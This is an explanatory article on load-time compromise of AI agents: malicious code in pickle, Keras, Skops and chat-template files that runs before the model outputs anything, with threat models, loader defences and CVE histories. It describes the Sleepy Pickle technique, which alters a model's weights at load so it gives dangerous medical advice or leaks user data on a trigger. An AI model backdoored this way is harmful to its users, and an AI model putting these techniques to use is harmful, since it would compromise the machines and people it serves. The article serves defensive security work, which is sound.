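# Load-Time Compromise of AI Agents: Malicious Code That Runs Before a Model Produces Output

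## What runs before a model produces its first token

Load-time compromise is an attack on an AI system in which malicious code runs while software is opening a file, before the system's language model has produced any output. The file might hold the model itself, a dataset, a configuration or a saved record of earlier work. Whoever prepared the file chose the code, which runs with the permissions of the program that opened the file. The attack can succeed without the model misbehaving or even finishing loading.

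### Agents and the files they load

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database connection. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes this arrangement as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides the scaffolding into a planning module, a memory that keeps state between turns and sessions, a layer that executes tools, an interface to other agents, and a runtime that connects all of these to the outside world.

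Most of those parts begin as something on a disk or in a database. An artifact is any file or record that an agent system loads, and a working agent may load several kinds:

- model weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds
- configuration files, which describe the model's structure, and sometimes remote code, meaning Python files in the same repository that the loading library runs if the user allows it
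- datasets, occasionally with a script for reading them
- a chat template, which is a small program that comes with a model and turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads
- saved agent state, the record of an agent's conversation, tool results and progress, which software reloads when the agent resumes

An agent that uses a provider's model over the internet still loads configuration and saved state, but the provider loads the weights on its own machines.

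The loading process is the operating-system process that reads an artifact. An operating system normally gives each process the rights of the account that started it, which determine the files it may open, the credentials it can find, and the networks it can reach. Code that starts running inside the loading process gets all of those rights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) uses the phrase "full system privileges" for remote code, which is a little loose, but also states more exactly that malicious Python in a model repository has the same privileges as any other Python on the machine. What the code can reach therefore depends on which account runs the loader and where it runs.

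### Turning bytes back into objects

A running program keeps its data in memory as objects, such as lists, tables, or a neural network with its layers linked together. Serialization packages these objects into bytes that a program can store or send, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Every artifact in the list above goes through some form of deserialization.

Deserializing simple data is close to copying it. But an object usually belongs to a class, a piece of code that defines what the object can do. To rebuild the object, the program reading the file may have to find that class, import the module that contains it and call a function to set the object up. The names of the class and the function often come from the file. If the program accepts any name, whoever wrote the file decides which functions the program calls.

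MITRE's *CWE-502*, the entry on unsafe deserialization in a public catalogue of software flaws, uses "gadgets" to mean objects and function calls that can trigger one another during deserialization. Attackers often find them in ordinary libraries. With suitable gadgets, an attacker doesn't need to supply new code, only data that names code already on the victim's machine.

MITRE's entry for this weakness dates from 2006 and covers Java, PHP, Ruby, JavaScript and Python, so the problem did not begin with AI. The entry now marks the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products, a label it otherwise gives only to industrial control systems.

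### From file to tool call

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, typically a word or part of a word. The model produces its answer one token at a time, each continuing the sequence so far. Chat also works this way. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs one of the most popular public model hubs, describes how software converts the messages into a single token sequence before passing it to the function that generates a reply.

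That fixes the order of events. Nine steps lie between a file on someone else's server and an action by an agent.

| Step | What happens | Where an attack acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the file | Software downloads the artifact, or reads it from a disk or database | The attacker's bytes arrive but do nothing yet |
| 2. Parse it | A reader splits the bytes into fields, lists and other structure | Load-time payload, if the parser has a flaw |
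| 3. Rebuild objects | The reader creates objects in memory, importing modules and calling functions as it goes | Load-time payload, in the typical case |
| 4. Model ready | The weights are in memory and the model can take input | A payload from step 2 or 3 has already started |
| 5. Template filled in | Software puts the conversation into the chat template and converts the result to tokens | Template injection |
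| 6. First token | The model starts to write | Output-stage attack begins |
| 7. Output review | A person or a program checks the model's text or requested actions before they take effect | Output-stage attack has to pass |
| 8. Human approval | A person must allow a proposed action before software performs it | Output-stage attack has to pass |
| 9. Tool call | Software performs the action | Output-stage attack reaches the outside world |

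A load-time payload is malicious code that runs while software is loading an artifact, before the model produces a token. Remote code belongs at step 3 because the library runs its Python files to build the model. An output-stage attack takes effect through the model's text or the tool calls it requests, so it cannot begin before step 6. Such an attack can work without a tool call, for instance when a person follows a malicious link in the model's answer.

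Not every agent has steps 7 and 8. *Human in the loop*, a documentation page for the agent-building library LangChain, describes one common implementation. After the model generates a response and before any tool runs, the software checks any tool calls in the response against the developer's policy. If the policy requires a decision, the agent pauses, and a reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it, or answer in the tool's place. A newer mode pauses each call separately as it starts, still before the tool itself runs. Calls that the policy doesn't cover run without a pause. Both modes need a tool call to examine, and there isn't one before step 6.

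Real agents also repeat steps in the table. After a tool call, the result goes back into the conversation and the software returns to step 5 for the next turn. If a tool call fetches a new dataset or model, the process starts again at step 1 for that file. By then the model has produced many tokens, but none that depend on the new file's contents. Pausing an agent can also add a load. When LangChain's software pauses for a human decision, it saves the agent's state to storage that developers must configure, so an agent with human approval switched on writes an extra artifact and later reads it back.

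### Code that runs when software fills in a template

The template in step 5 can be dangerous, which most people would not expect. Models use different markers to show where a user's message ends and the assistant's begins, and even two chat models built on the same base model can use entirely different ones. According to Hugging Face, a model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers, so its publisher ships the right template with it. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of the guidance, describes the template as a string in Jinja, a templating language for Python, stored with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Jinja is a small programming language with loops and conditions, so software has to execute the template.

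Template injection means placing instructions in a template so that the software filling it in executes them. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a case in SGLang, an open-source framework for serving language models. The attacker puts a malicious chat template in the metadata of a GGUF model file, which the victim downloads and loads. The attacker's Python code runs only when a request reaches the part of the server that ranks documents by relevance and SGLang fills in the template. The code then has the same rights as the SGLang service. The attack works because SGLang used Jinja's ordinary environment instead of the available sandboxed one. CERT/CC recommended the sandboxed environment but got no response from the project's maintainers.

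This kind of code counts as load-time compromise, although it runs after deserialization and so exploits a different flaw. It arrives in the same model file, runs with the permissions of the process that serves the model, and acts before the model has produced any tokens to check.

A template can also do harm without running Python, by inserting extra text into the model's input. This is an output-stage attack because it works only if it changes the model's reply.

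### What the attacker has and what the attacker lacks

A threat model describes an attacker's target, goals and capabilities. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful threat model for load-time attacks. It divides the target into the user's environment (the operating system and an installed machine-learning framework), the model artifact, and the framework's own loading function.

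- The attacker controls a file. The attacker can create it, modify it and distribute it.
- The attacker has no prior access to the victim's system, and cannot influence the environment, the configuration settings or the options that the victim passes to the loading function.
- The file arrives in one of two ways. Either the attacker uploads it to a trusted public platform such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or GitHub under the guise of something legitimate, or the attacker sends it privately, by email or cloud storage.
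- The goal is arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any commands on the host. How the model behaves is beside the point.

An attacker under this threat model cannot change the user's settings. If a library blocks remote code until the user sets a flag, an attack can work only if the user has set that flag or the loader has a flaw.

*DITTO* (2026), which describes a scanner for model files in the pickle format, contains a second formal statement that agrees on the main points but covers only pickle files from public hubs. It assumes that the user knows the proper loading function and that neither the user's machine nor the framework was compromised beforehand. The harms it lists are remote code execution, data theft, file manipulation and changes to security-sensitive state. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) extends the statement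 by Digregorio and colleagues beyond loading to inference (running the model) and training, so it includes code that waits until step 5, as the SGLang template does. It also limits the attacker to the privileges of the user running the model.

All three statements are about people loading models, and they fit agents less well in two ways. First, an agent's software may fetch and load a file that nobody chose, whereas a person who loads a model has at least picked it. Second, saved agent state is normally kept in the operator's own storage, so an attacker needs a way to write there before tampering with it. That is more than "no prior access" allows, though it can be much less than control of the machine. For agents, then, the attacker controls a file or a record, and how the attacker got to write the record is a separate question in each case.

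Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier measurements that found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts during three months of monitoring Hugging Face. They also cite a much larger figure from the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI's figure counts warnings, which a harmless file with an unusual feature can trigger, so it is weak evidence of how many attackers there are. The figure of 91 is tiny for a hub with more than two million models, but it includes only what the researchers knew how to look for.

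### Backdoored models and prompt injection

A backdoored model has been trained to misbehave, often only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The payload is in the weights, and Chu classifies it as dormant because it may stay inactive through thousands of sessions or never activate during testing. The file can load without incident, and any harm comes through the model's output, from step 6 on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction when it discusses roughly 100 harmful models that the security company JFrog reported on Hugging Face, one of which gave the attacker a remote command line as soon as a user loaded it. These were "ordinary code execution hidden in model artifacts", with no learned backdoor involved.

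Prompt injection puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. It works only if a running model is fooled into following them, and it takes effect through what the model then writes or requests. A load-time payload runs before the model produces any output and does not depend on fooling it, so training the model to resist manipulation does not stop the attack.

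OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 4, 2026 list for language-model applications, although relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list separates supply chain risks from data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A malicious model file fits most naturally under supply chain.

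In its request for information, NIST acknowledges that agents share some risks with other software, such as authentication and memory-management flaws, but sets these aside to concentrate on risks that come from the model: adversarial inputs, poisoned training data, deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. By its mechanism, a load-time payload belongs with the risks NIST set aside. This scope is reasonable for a request for information, but a company that planned its agent security around the model-specific risks alone would not account for a file that runs code when software opens it.

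### Formats that hold data and formats that hold instructions

How much an attacker can do at step 3 depends heavily on the file format. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish code-based formats, which serialize the model's code objects directly, from data-based formats, which describe the model declaratively, for example as JSON text listing the layers and their sizes. The framework then builds the model from that description. They also consider whether the file is self-contained, with everything the framework needs to restore the model in one call. Some files hold only the weights, so the user must supply the model's definition separately.

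Some data-based formats, though not all, are close to safe. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, represents a model as a graph of operations from a limited, predefined set, which makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. This restriction also makes ONNX less flexible. Many models cannot be converted to it, and the result is better suited to running a model than training one. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can use plain JSON because its models all have the same basic structure, so the file does not need to contain code.

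TensorFlow's SavedModel format shows why the rule fails in general. It is also data-based, storing a computation graph and weights, but the graph can contain operations so powerful that TensorFlow's own developers describe the format as insecure for untrusted models. A sufficiently rich description of a computation is a program, whatever notation it uses. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's expressiveness matters more than its file type, because the more kinds of model a format can describe, the more an attacker can do with it. Google's security team told them, during their work on flaws in Keras, a framework whose main format uses JSON, that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

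Storing only the weights avoids much of the problem, but the weights are useless without code that defines the model's structure. If that code comes from an unverified source, it brings back the same risk, even when the weights are harmless. Remote code is the convenient way to get it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* describes how a single loading call in Hugging Face's transformers library downloads several files, and with the trust flag on, any Python among them can run automatically.

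Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, is at the other end of the scale: its files contain instructions that the program loading them executes. Pickle is widely used in large part because Python is. In a 2022 Kaggle survey, 88 percent of machine-learning practitioners named Python as their main language. Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the official documentation of five major frameworks in 2025 and found that PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost still offered unrestricted pickle as a way to save a complete model.

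## Pickle model files: how opening a file can run a program

A small interpreter in Python's standard library carries out a pickle file's instructions in order and returns the object they build. Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine".

The pickle machine executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It keeps its working data in a stack and a memo. Instructions add objects to the top of the stack or remove them from it. The memo is a numbered store for objects that a later instruction needs again, such as a list that appears twice in a model. At STOP, the machine returns the object on top of the stack to the caller as the loaded object.

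Most instructions do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering several objects into a list. *DITTO* sorts the security-sensitive ones into three types. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name from the Python installation. Invoke instructions call it with arguments from the stack. Alter instructions change an existing object, which may be outside the model. An import followed by a call is enough for an attack. The lack of loops doesn't prevent this, because a single call to a Python function can run a whole program supplied as text.

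### A harmless pickle, traced through the stack

These two lines of Python load a complete pickle, the text between the double quotes. The pickle is modeled on an example in the documentation for Python's *pickle* module but calls a safer function.

```python
import pickle
pickle.loads(b"cbuiltins\nprint\n(S'This file was opened'\ntR.")
```

When someone runs this, "This file was opened" appears on the screen because the pickle calls `print`, although the program itself never does. `loads` reads a pickle from memory, and `load` reads one from a file. Each `\n` stands for the end of a line.

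| Part of the pickle | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `builtins` and `print` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `builtins` and finds the function `print` in it | the function `print` |
| `(` | MARK | Puts down a marker | `print`, marker |
| `S'This file was opened'` | STRING | Puts the text on the stack | `print`, marker, text |
| `t` | TUPLE | Packs everything above the marker into one group of arguments | `print`, arguments |
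| `R` | REDUCE | Takes both off the stack and calls the function with the arguments, so the line appears on the screen | `None` |
| `.` | STOP | Hands back the top object | empty |

The line appears when REDUCE runs, before `loads` returns. `loads` then returns `None`, Python's object for "nothing", because `print` returns `None`. A program might check whether it received a model and raise an error if it didn't, but by then the function has already run.

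The version in Python's documentation has the same structure, but the `c` is followed by the name of a function that passes a command to the operating system. Python's *pickletools* is the right tool for inspecting a suspicious pickle because it lists the instructions without executing them. The `pickle` module also has a command-line viewer, but it loads the file to display it.

### Why the format has to call functions

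Pickle stores functions and classes only by name, alongside each object's data. Their code stays in the library that defines them. To restore an ordinary object, Python finds the class, creates an empty instance and fills in the saved values. This lets a developer fix a bug in a class and have objects saved years ago load with the fix.

Restoring some objects requires running a function. For example, a tensor, the block of numbers that makes up a model's weights, may keep its numbers somewhere else, so a function has to fetch them. A class can specify this function in a method called `__reduce__`. When Python saves the object, it calls `__reduce__`, which usually returns the function and its arguments. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. On loading, the pickle machine calls that function with those arguments and treats the result as the restored object. *PICKLEBALL*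 (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights from a named file.

The loader cannot determine whether the function and arguments in a file came from a sensible `__reduce__` method. Anyone can create a file equivalent to the example above by writing a class whose `__reduce__` method returns `print` and a line of text, or by typing the instructions by hand. The file stores only the function's name, so the function must already exist on the victim's machine, but Python's standard library includes functions that run operating-system commands.

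This risk has been known since at least Python 2.2, whose documentation advised against unpickling strings of dubious origin. The loading code contained some safety checks through that version, but the developers removed them in version 2.3 and abandoned "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. They explained in comments that nobody had done a sufficient security analysis and that no use case justified doing one. Public hubs that host strangers' models are such a use case, but pickle was already the convenient way to save a Python object when they appeared. The current documentation opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

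### What happens inside `torch.load`

PyTorch is the main framework for developing models, and its functions `torch.save` and `torch.load` use pickle by default. A saved model, or checkpoint, is normally a ZIP archive whose name ends in `.pt` or `.pth`. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive contains a pickle called `data.pkl`, a folder of the tensors' raw numbers, and small files recording the version and byte order. The pickle mostly describes how the numbers fit together, so the part that can run code may be tiny even in a checkpoint of many gigabytes.

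Without restrictions, a call to `torch.load` goes through three stages:

1. PyTorch opens the archive and finds `data.pkl`.
2. The pickle machine executes the instructions in it, and PyTorch fetches the tensors' numbers as the instructions refer to them.
3. PyTorch returns the finished object, which is usually a state dict, a table pairing the name of each parameter with its tensor.

The user's program then calls `load_state_dict` to copy those tensors into a model it has already built. The model cannot take input until this is done. A payload in `data.pkl` runs at stage 2, so the program must still make at least one more function call before the model is ready to generate its first token.

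For compatibility, PyTorch recommends saving a state dict instead of a complete model. This does little to protect someone who loads a file with an unrestricted loader, because whoever wrote the file chose the contents of `data.pkl` and can include a payload in a file that otherwise holds an ordinary state dict.

This is also why a compromised model can still work normally. The security company Trail of Bits explained in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) that an attacker can easily insert instructions into the pickle of a working model. As long as the model is on top of the stack at STOP, the caller receives it intact. Its weights are unchanged, so it gives the same answers as before, and no test of its behaviour will reveal the extra call. The payload need not delay loading, either. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a PyTorch model on Hugging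 Face whose code gave a remote attacker a command line. On systems other than Windows, it did this in a separate thread, which leaves the loader free to finish.

A payload can also change the model itself. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on GPT-2-XL, an early language model, with a technique it named Sleepy Pickle. Code in the pickle altered a small subset of the weights in memory during loading, so that the model would tell users that drinking bleach cures flu. The added code increased the file's size by less than 0.1 percent. The weights stored in the file were unchanged, so comparing them with the originals would not have revealed the attack. In another demonstration, the payload replaced the function that runs the model with one that recorded users' private data and released it when a secret word appeared in the input.

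Sleepy Pickle runs its payload when the file loads and causes harm later through the model's output. A reviewer might well catch the medical advice, but the code behind it has already run and could have done other things too. Trail of Bits points out that even a pickle that contains no model can corrupt a local model if software loads the two together, which matters for an agent whose process reads several artifacts. The company also notes that attackers don't know the environment their code will run in, and that isolation, limited privileges or a firewall may stop it from doing serious damage.

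### PyTorch's weights-only loader

In response, PyTorch 1.13 added a restricted loader in late 2022, which developers turn on by passing `weights_only=True` to `torch.load`. The message for the original code change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, lists what the loader would accept: simple values such as numbers and text, lists and dictionaries of them, and PyTorch's own types for tensors, their storage and model parameters.

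The loader is a rewritten pickle machine that reads the same instructions but never imports a module just because a file names one. When an instruction names a function or class, the loader looks for the name on an allowlist and stops with an error if it isn't there. Comments in PyTorch's source code show that the list now also includes the framework's functions for rebuilding tensors and two container types from the standard library. Users can add other names. If a checkpoint contained the instructions from the example above, this loader would stop at the first one, the import of `print`, and nothing would appear on the screen.

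For more than two years the protection was optional, and a plain call to `torch.load` still used unrestricted pickle. Starting in version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that this default would change. In November 2024 the developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the restricted loader had become the default in the nightly test builds. The announcement cited a case in which an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, attacked model training on a large cluster, partly by putting code-execution exploits into checkpoints. On January 29, 2025, PyTorch (2025) announced version 2.6, the first full release with the new default.

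The new default broke some existing code, as its developers had said it would. State dicts made of plain tensors still load, but complete models saved as Python objects fail, and arrays from NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, may need additions to the allowlist. The error message offers two workarounds, both with a warning to proceed only if the source is trustworthy. The first, which a user in a hurry will probably choose, is to set `weights_only` to `False`. This "will likely succeed" but can result in arbitrary code execution. The second is to allow the particular function or class by name.

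Users often can't choose the weights-only loader because its default settings reject the model they want. Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular repositories in their survey that offered only pickle models, and traced the functions and classes used by the models in 1,426 of them. In 219 of those repositories, or 15.4 percent, at least one model needed a function or class that the loader does not allow by default. Many of these came from reputable libraries, including NumPy and Hugging Face's transformers. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

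Flair, a library for processing text, has a model called `ner-english-fast` that picks out names of people, places and organisations in English text and has had more than a million downloads. The model needs functions and classes outside the allowlist, so Flair's own loading function explicitly switches off the weights-only loader. A user who follows the model's instructions therefore loads it without that protection, and no error message appears. Kellas and colleagues reviewed the model by hand and found it harmless, but Hugging Face's model scanner still warns of suspicious imports in it. Users have to decide for themselves whether to heed such a warning, because Flair's loading function would run malicious code if a model file contained it.

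Flair's maintainers had a fair reason for their decision, because their users could not otherwise load existing models. But the decision applies to every pickle opened through the same function, including files the maintainers have never seen. Digregorio and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker cannot change the victim's settings, but an attacker does not need to change them in this case.

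An operator can override a library's choice of loader by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes every `torch.load` call in a process use the restricted loader. Models like Flair's will then fail to load until someone works out which names to allow.

PyTorch warns that the restricted loader does not prevent a file from exhausting the machine's resources, and that a malformed file might still corrupt memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 that let a crafted checkpoint corrupt memory, and potentially execute code, even with `weights_only=True`. Exploiting such a bug takes far more skill than naming a function in a pickle. Still, the protection depends on the version of PyTorch, and an agent running an old version may not have the protection its developers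 think it has.

### How common pickle files are

Ten times over about two years, Kellas and colleagues recorded the model formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last point, in March 2025, about 44.9 percent of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle.

Repositories with pickle models had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Of those, 1.7 billion went to repositories that also offered the model in Safetensors, a Hugging Face format that stores only numbers. Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model, so a download of such a repository doesn't show that anyone opened the pickle. Repositories with only pickle models still had over 400 million downloads a month.

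*DITTO* reports a newer and much lower figure, finding pickle-based files in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3 percent. The repositories were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The researchers picked out 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. They accepted 8,859 as pickle files because Hugging Face's scanner had valid results for them, and checked the rest separately, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container. This left 9,544 pickle-based files, whose publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

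The 44.9 and 9.3 percent figures cover different kinds of repositories, so the gap between them does not establish a decline. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, including old ones that still hold the files their publishers first uploaded, while *DITTO* covers only repositories less than a year old. The methods also differ, since Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions alone. People publishing models may now choose pickle less often, but showing this would require the same count on the same kind of repository at two dates. Kellas and colleagues found that downloads of pickle models were still rising over the two years they studied. On either figure, someone deciding what an agent may load can expect it to encounter pickle files regularly, including some from well-known companies.

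### Flagged files and malicious files

Counts of dangerous pickle files vary widely because they measure different things. A scanner flags a file when it finds potentially harmful code, such as an import of a risky function. Someone has to establish what the code does, and ideally why it is there, before calling the file malicious.

Protect AI's large total, mentioned earlier, is a count of flags, and it includes formats other than pickle. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) explains that the company treats any arbitrary code execution as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. That is a defensible rule for deciding which files to allow.

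Scanners can flag pickle files that contain no attack. Zhao and colleagues scanned Hugging Face models for risky functions and found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle files. This basic Python function fetches part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels it unsafe because it can reach dangerous functions, but ordinary model code uses it routinely. The researchers inspected the arguments passed to it and found no malicious uses. JFrog (2025) similarly judged that more than 96 percent of the models Hugging Face marked "unsafe" through pickle scanning were false alarms. JFrog was promoting a rival scanner at the time, so it had an interest in a high number. But Hugging Face also acknowledges on its *Third-party scanner* page that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

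The pattern is the same in newer files. Of the 8,859 files in *DITTO*'s sample with a scan result, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". *DITTO* treated those 21 as harmless in its own evaluation.

The best historical count of confirmed malicious files is the 91 models mentioned earlier, from the study by Zhao and colleagues. They ran their detection system, MalHug, on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and experienced researchers reviewed the suspicious code by hand. The copy held about 706,000 models, so roughly one in 7,800 was confirmed malicious. Protect AI flagged more than 500 times as many models in a scan of about twice as many repositories.

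Even among the 91, some files were researchers' proofs of concept rather than attacks, and did no direct harm. But the two are hard to tell apart. One account had uploaded ten models marked "for research use" with a warning not to download them, yet loading them connected the machine to outside servers and gave whoever ran those servers control of it. Others stole information or collected details about the system they were running on.

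Of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found, 76 used pickle or a close relative. The other 15 were Keras models, with the code in a type of layer that can hold arbitrary Python. The malicious files were published between March 2022 and June 2024, before PyTorch changed its default, so the count does not measure how many are in circulation now. Known samples remain scarce. To test their restricted loader, Kellas and colleagues gathered 82 malicious pickles that earlier researchers had identified on Hugging Face and built two more themselves.

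## Keras and Skops: code execution through formats presented as safe

Avoiding pickle does not by itself stop a model file from running code. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano found six previously unknown flaws in two tools that describe models in JSON and that their developers promoted as safer. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code during loading.

The study examined how popular frameworks and hubs handle the risks of sharing models, whether methods that promise security while saving a complete model are secure, and whether practitioners' beliefs about those methods are accurate.

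To answer the first, the researchers compared five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). Hugging Face was the only hub that documented any scanning of uploaded models. PyTorch Hub had no protection. It fetches a repository from GitHub and runs the Python in it. Among the frameworks, only two options restored a complete model from one file and came with an explicit promise of security. These were Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for sharing scikit-learn models. The researchers searched the source code of both by hand for ways to attack them.

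Safe mode and Keras's main format did not yet have any CVEs (identifiers for publicly known software flaws), and Skops had only one. These low counts were weak evidence of safety. In January 2025, for example, the Keras developers fixed an unsafe use of pickle without publishing an advisory. Someone had reported it about eleven months earlier to a bug-bounty site, which appears to have rejected the report.

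### From a name in JSON to a function call

JSON is a text format for names, numbers and lists. It has no instructions, so parsing it produces only data. The danger comes from what the loader then does with that data.

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that holds the model's weights, its training state, and a JSON description of its structure. For each layer, the description names a Python module and a class in it, and gives some settings. The loader imports the module and calls the class with those settings to build the layer. A pickle performs the same import and call, but here the loader's own code carries them out. If the loader accepts the name of something other than a layer, such as a function that runs operating-system commands, it will call that instead.

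Similarly, a `.skops` file contains JSON that describes a tree of nodes, and the library has a Python routine for rebuilding each type of node.

Safetensors, by contrast, stores only numbers and a JSON header that lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position. The loader uses the header to find the numbers and copy them into memory. It never looks up a Python function by a name in the file, so an attacker can't use such a lookup to run code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* credits this simple design with preventing code execution entirely.

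### Three ways around Keras's safe mode

Keras lets developers put any Python function into a model by wrapping it in a Lambda layer, and a saved model can contain the function's compiled code. Safe mode, which is on by default, is supposed to stop Keras from loading that code. Keras' *Whole model saving & loading* describes the setting narrowly, as "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization", but it warns of arbitrary code execution only when the setting is off, so a reader could easily conclude that leaving it on prevents code execution.

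The first flaw let a model file run code without a Lambda layer. Keras barely checked what kind of object a name in the JSON referred to, so a file could present an ordinary Python function as a layer, supply its arguments, and have Keras call it while building the model. The developers responded by limiting imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

That list still left attackers many options. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of carrying its own code, and safe mode allowed references to functions inside Keras. The researchers built a model that used one of these functions to turn off safe mode during loading, after which other Keras functions could load code without restriction. The second fix accepts only objects of a class that Keras uses for saveable parts of a model and blocks several internal functions by name.

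The third flaw took no skill to exploit. Keras still reads models in HDF5, its older format, which can also contain Lambda layers. If a user loaded such a file with safe mode explicitly on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning or an error. The documentation said that safe mode applied only to the newer format. However, in the text published as OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the researcher who reported the flaw describes asking several colleagues, all cybersecurity researchers, what they would expect to happen. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

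### Skops and the list of types to approve

Before loading a file, a Skops user can list the types in it that Skops does not trust by default. The user reviews the list and approves types individually, and loading fails if any are not approved. This check happens before the loader rebuilds anything, which is early enough to stop a load-time payload, but it only works if the list matches what the loader will do.

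In two of the three flaws, what Skops asked the user to approve did not match what the file could run, so even a careful reviewer would have approved the files. The first flaw was in nodes that fetch a method from an object. Skops checked the object's stated class but not which part of the object the file asked for, so an attacker could start from a harmless object and reach Python's internals. In the demonstration, the user had to approve only something like Python's integer type. The second flaw was in nodes that call functions from Python's standard `operator` module. Skops showed the user a full name taken from the file but ignored the first half when loading, so a name that appeared to belong to scikit-learn could call something quite different.

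The third Skops flaw resembles the HDF5 one. Skops loads a model to generate its model card, a page documenting the model. If the file was not a ZIP archive, Skops silently loaded it with joblib, a library that relies on pickle, without applying any of its own checks.

| Flaw | CVE number | Fixed in | Hugging Face's label for the test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: function accepted as a layer | CVE-2025-1550 | Keras 3.9 | Unsafe |
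| Keras: safe mode turned off from inside the file | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | Keras 3.11.0 | None (one scan never finished) |
| Keras: safe mode ignored for HDF5 | CVE-2025-9905 | Keras 3.11.3 | Unsafe |
| Skops: unchecked method access | CVE-2025-54413 | Skops 0.12.0 | Safe |
| Skops: misleading function name | CVE-2025-54412 | Skops 0.12.0 | Safe |
| Skops: silent switch to joblib | CVE-2025-54886 | Skops 0.13.0 | Unsafe |

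The second Keras flaw has two CVE numbers because one covers a file-download method that the researchers used as an optional step. Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog independently reported the download method at about the same time.

### Google and the Keras team on what safe mode promises

The researchers reported all three Keras flaws to Google's open-source security team, which marked the HDF5 report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team explained that it had changed its view after the second flaw and now "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Developers commit to defending a security boundary, so any way around it counts as a vulnerability. The team advised, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection."

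Google added that it did not speak for the Keras team, which might disagree, and the team did. The researcher had suggested that Keras stop with an error when someone requested safe mode for an HDF5 file. The Keras team went further and extended safe mode's restrictions to that older format.

Both positions are reasonable. Google declined to guarantee something it thought Python could not deliver, and the Keras team fixed a vulnerability that it could fix. The team has continued to fix such vulnerabilities, and its January 2026 release notes, reproduced in *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, list another safe-mode bypass under security fixes. That bypass, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-1462*, let a Keras file load an external TensorFlow model whose code ran when someone used the model.

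More flaws have followed the six, though. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, includes a case in which Keras loaded a PyTorch component wrapped as a layer and ran the pickle inside it, even with safe mode on. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) describes a July 2026 flaw in Keras 3.14.0, where the check on Lambda layers failed if a program rebuilt a layer directly from its configuration without explicitly setting safe mode on or off. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) records a similar gap for wrapped PyTorch components in version 3.15.0. So far the record supports Google's judgement. Safe mode blocks some attacks and is worth leaving on, but operators should expect more ways around it.

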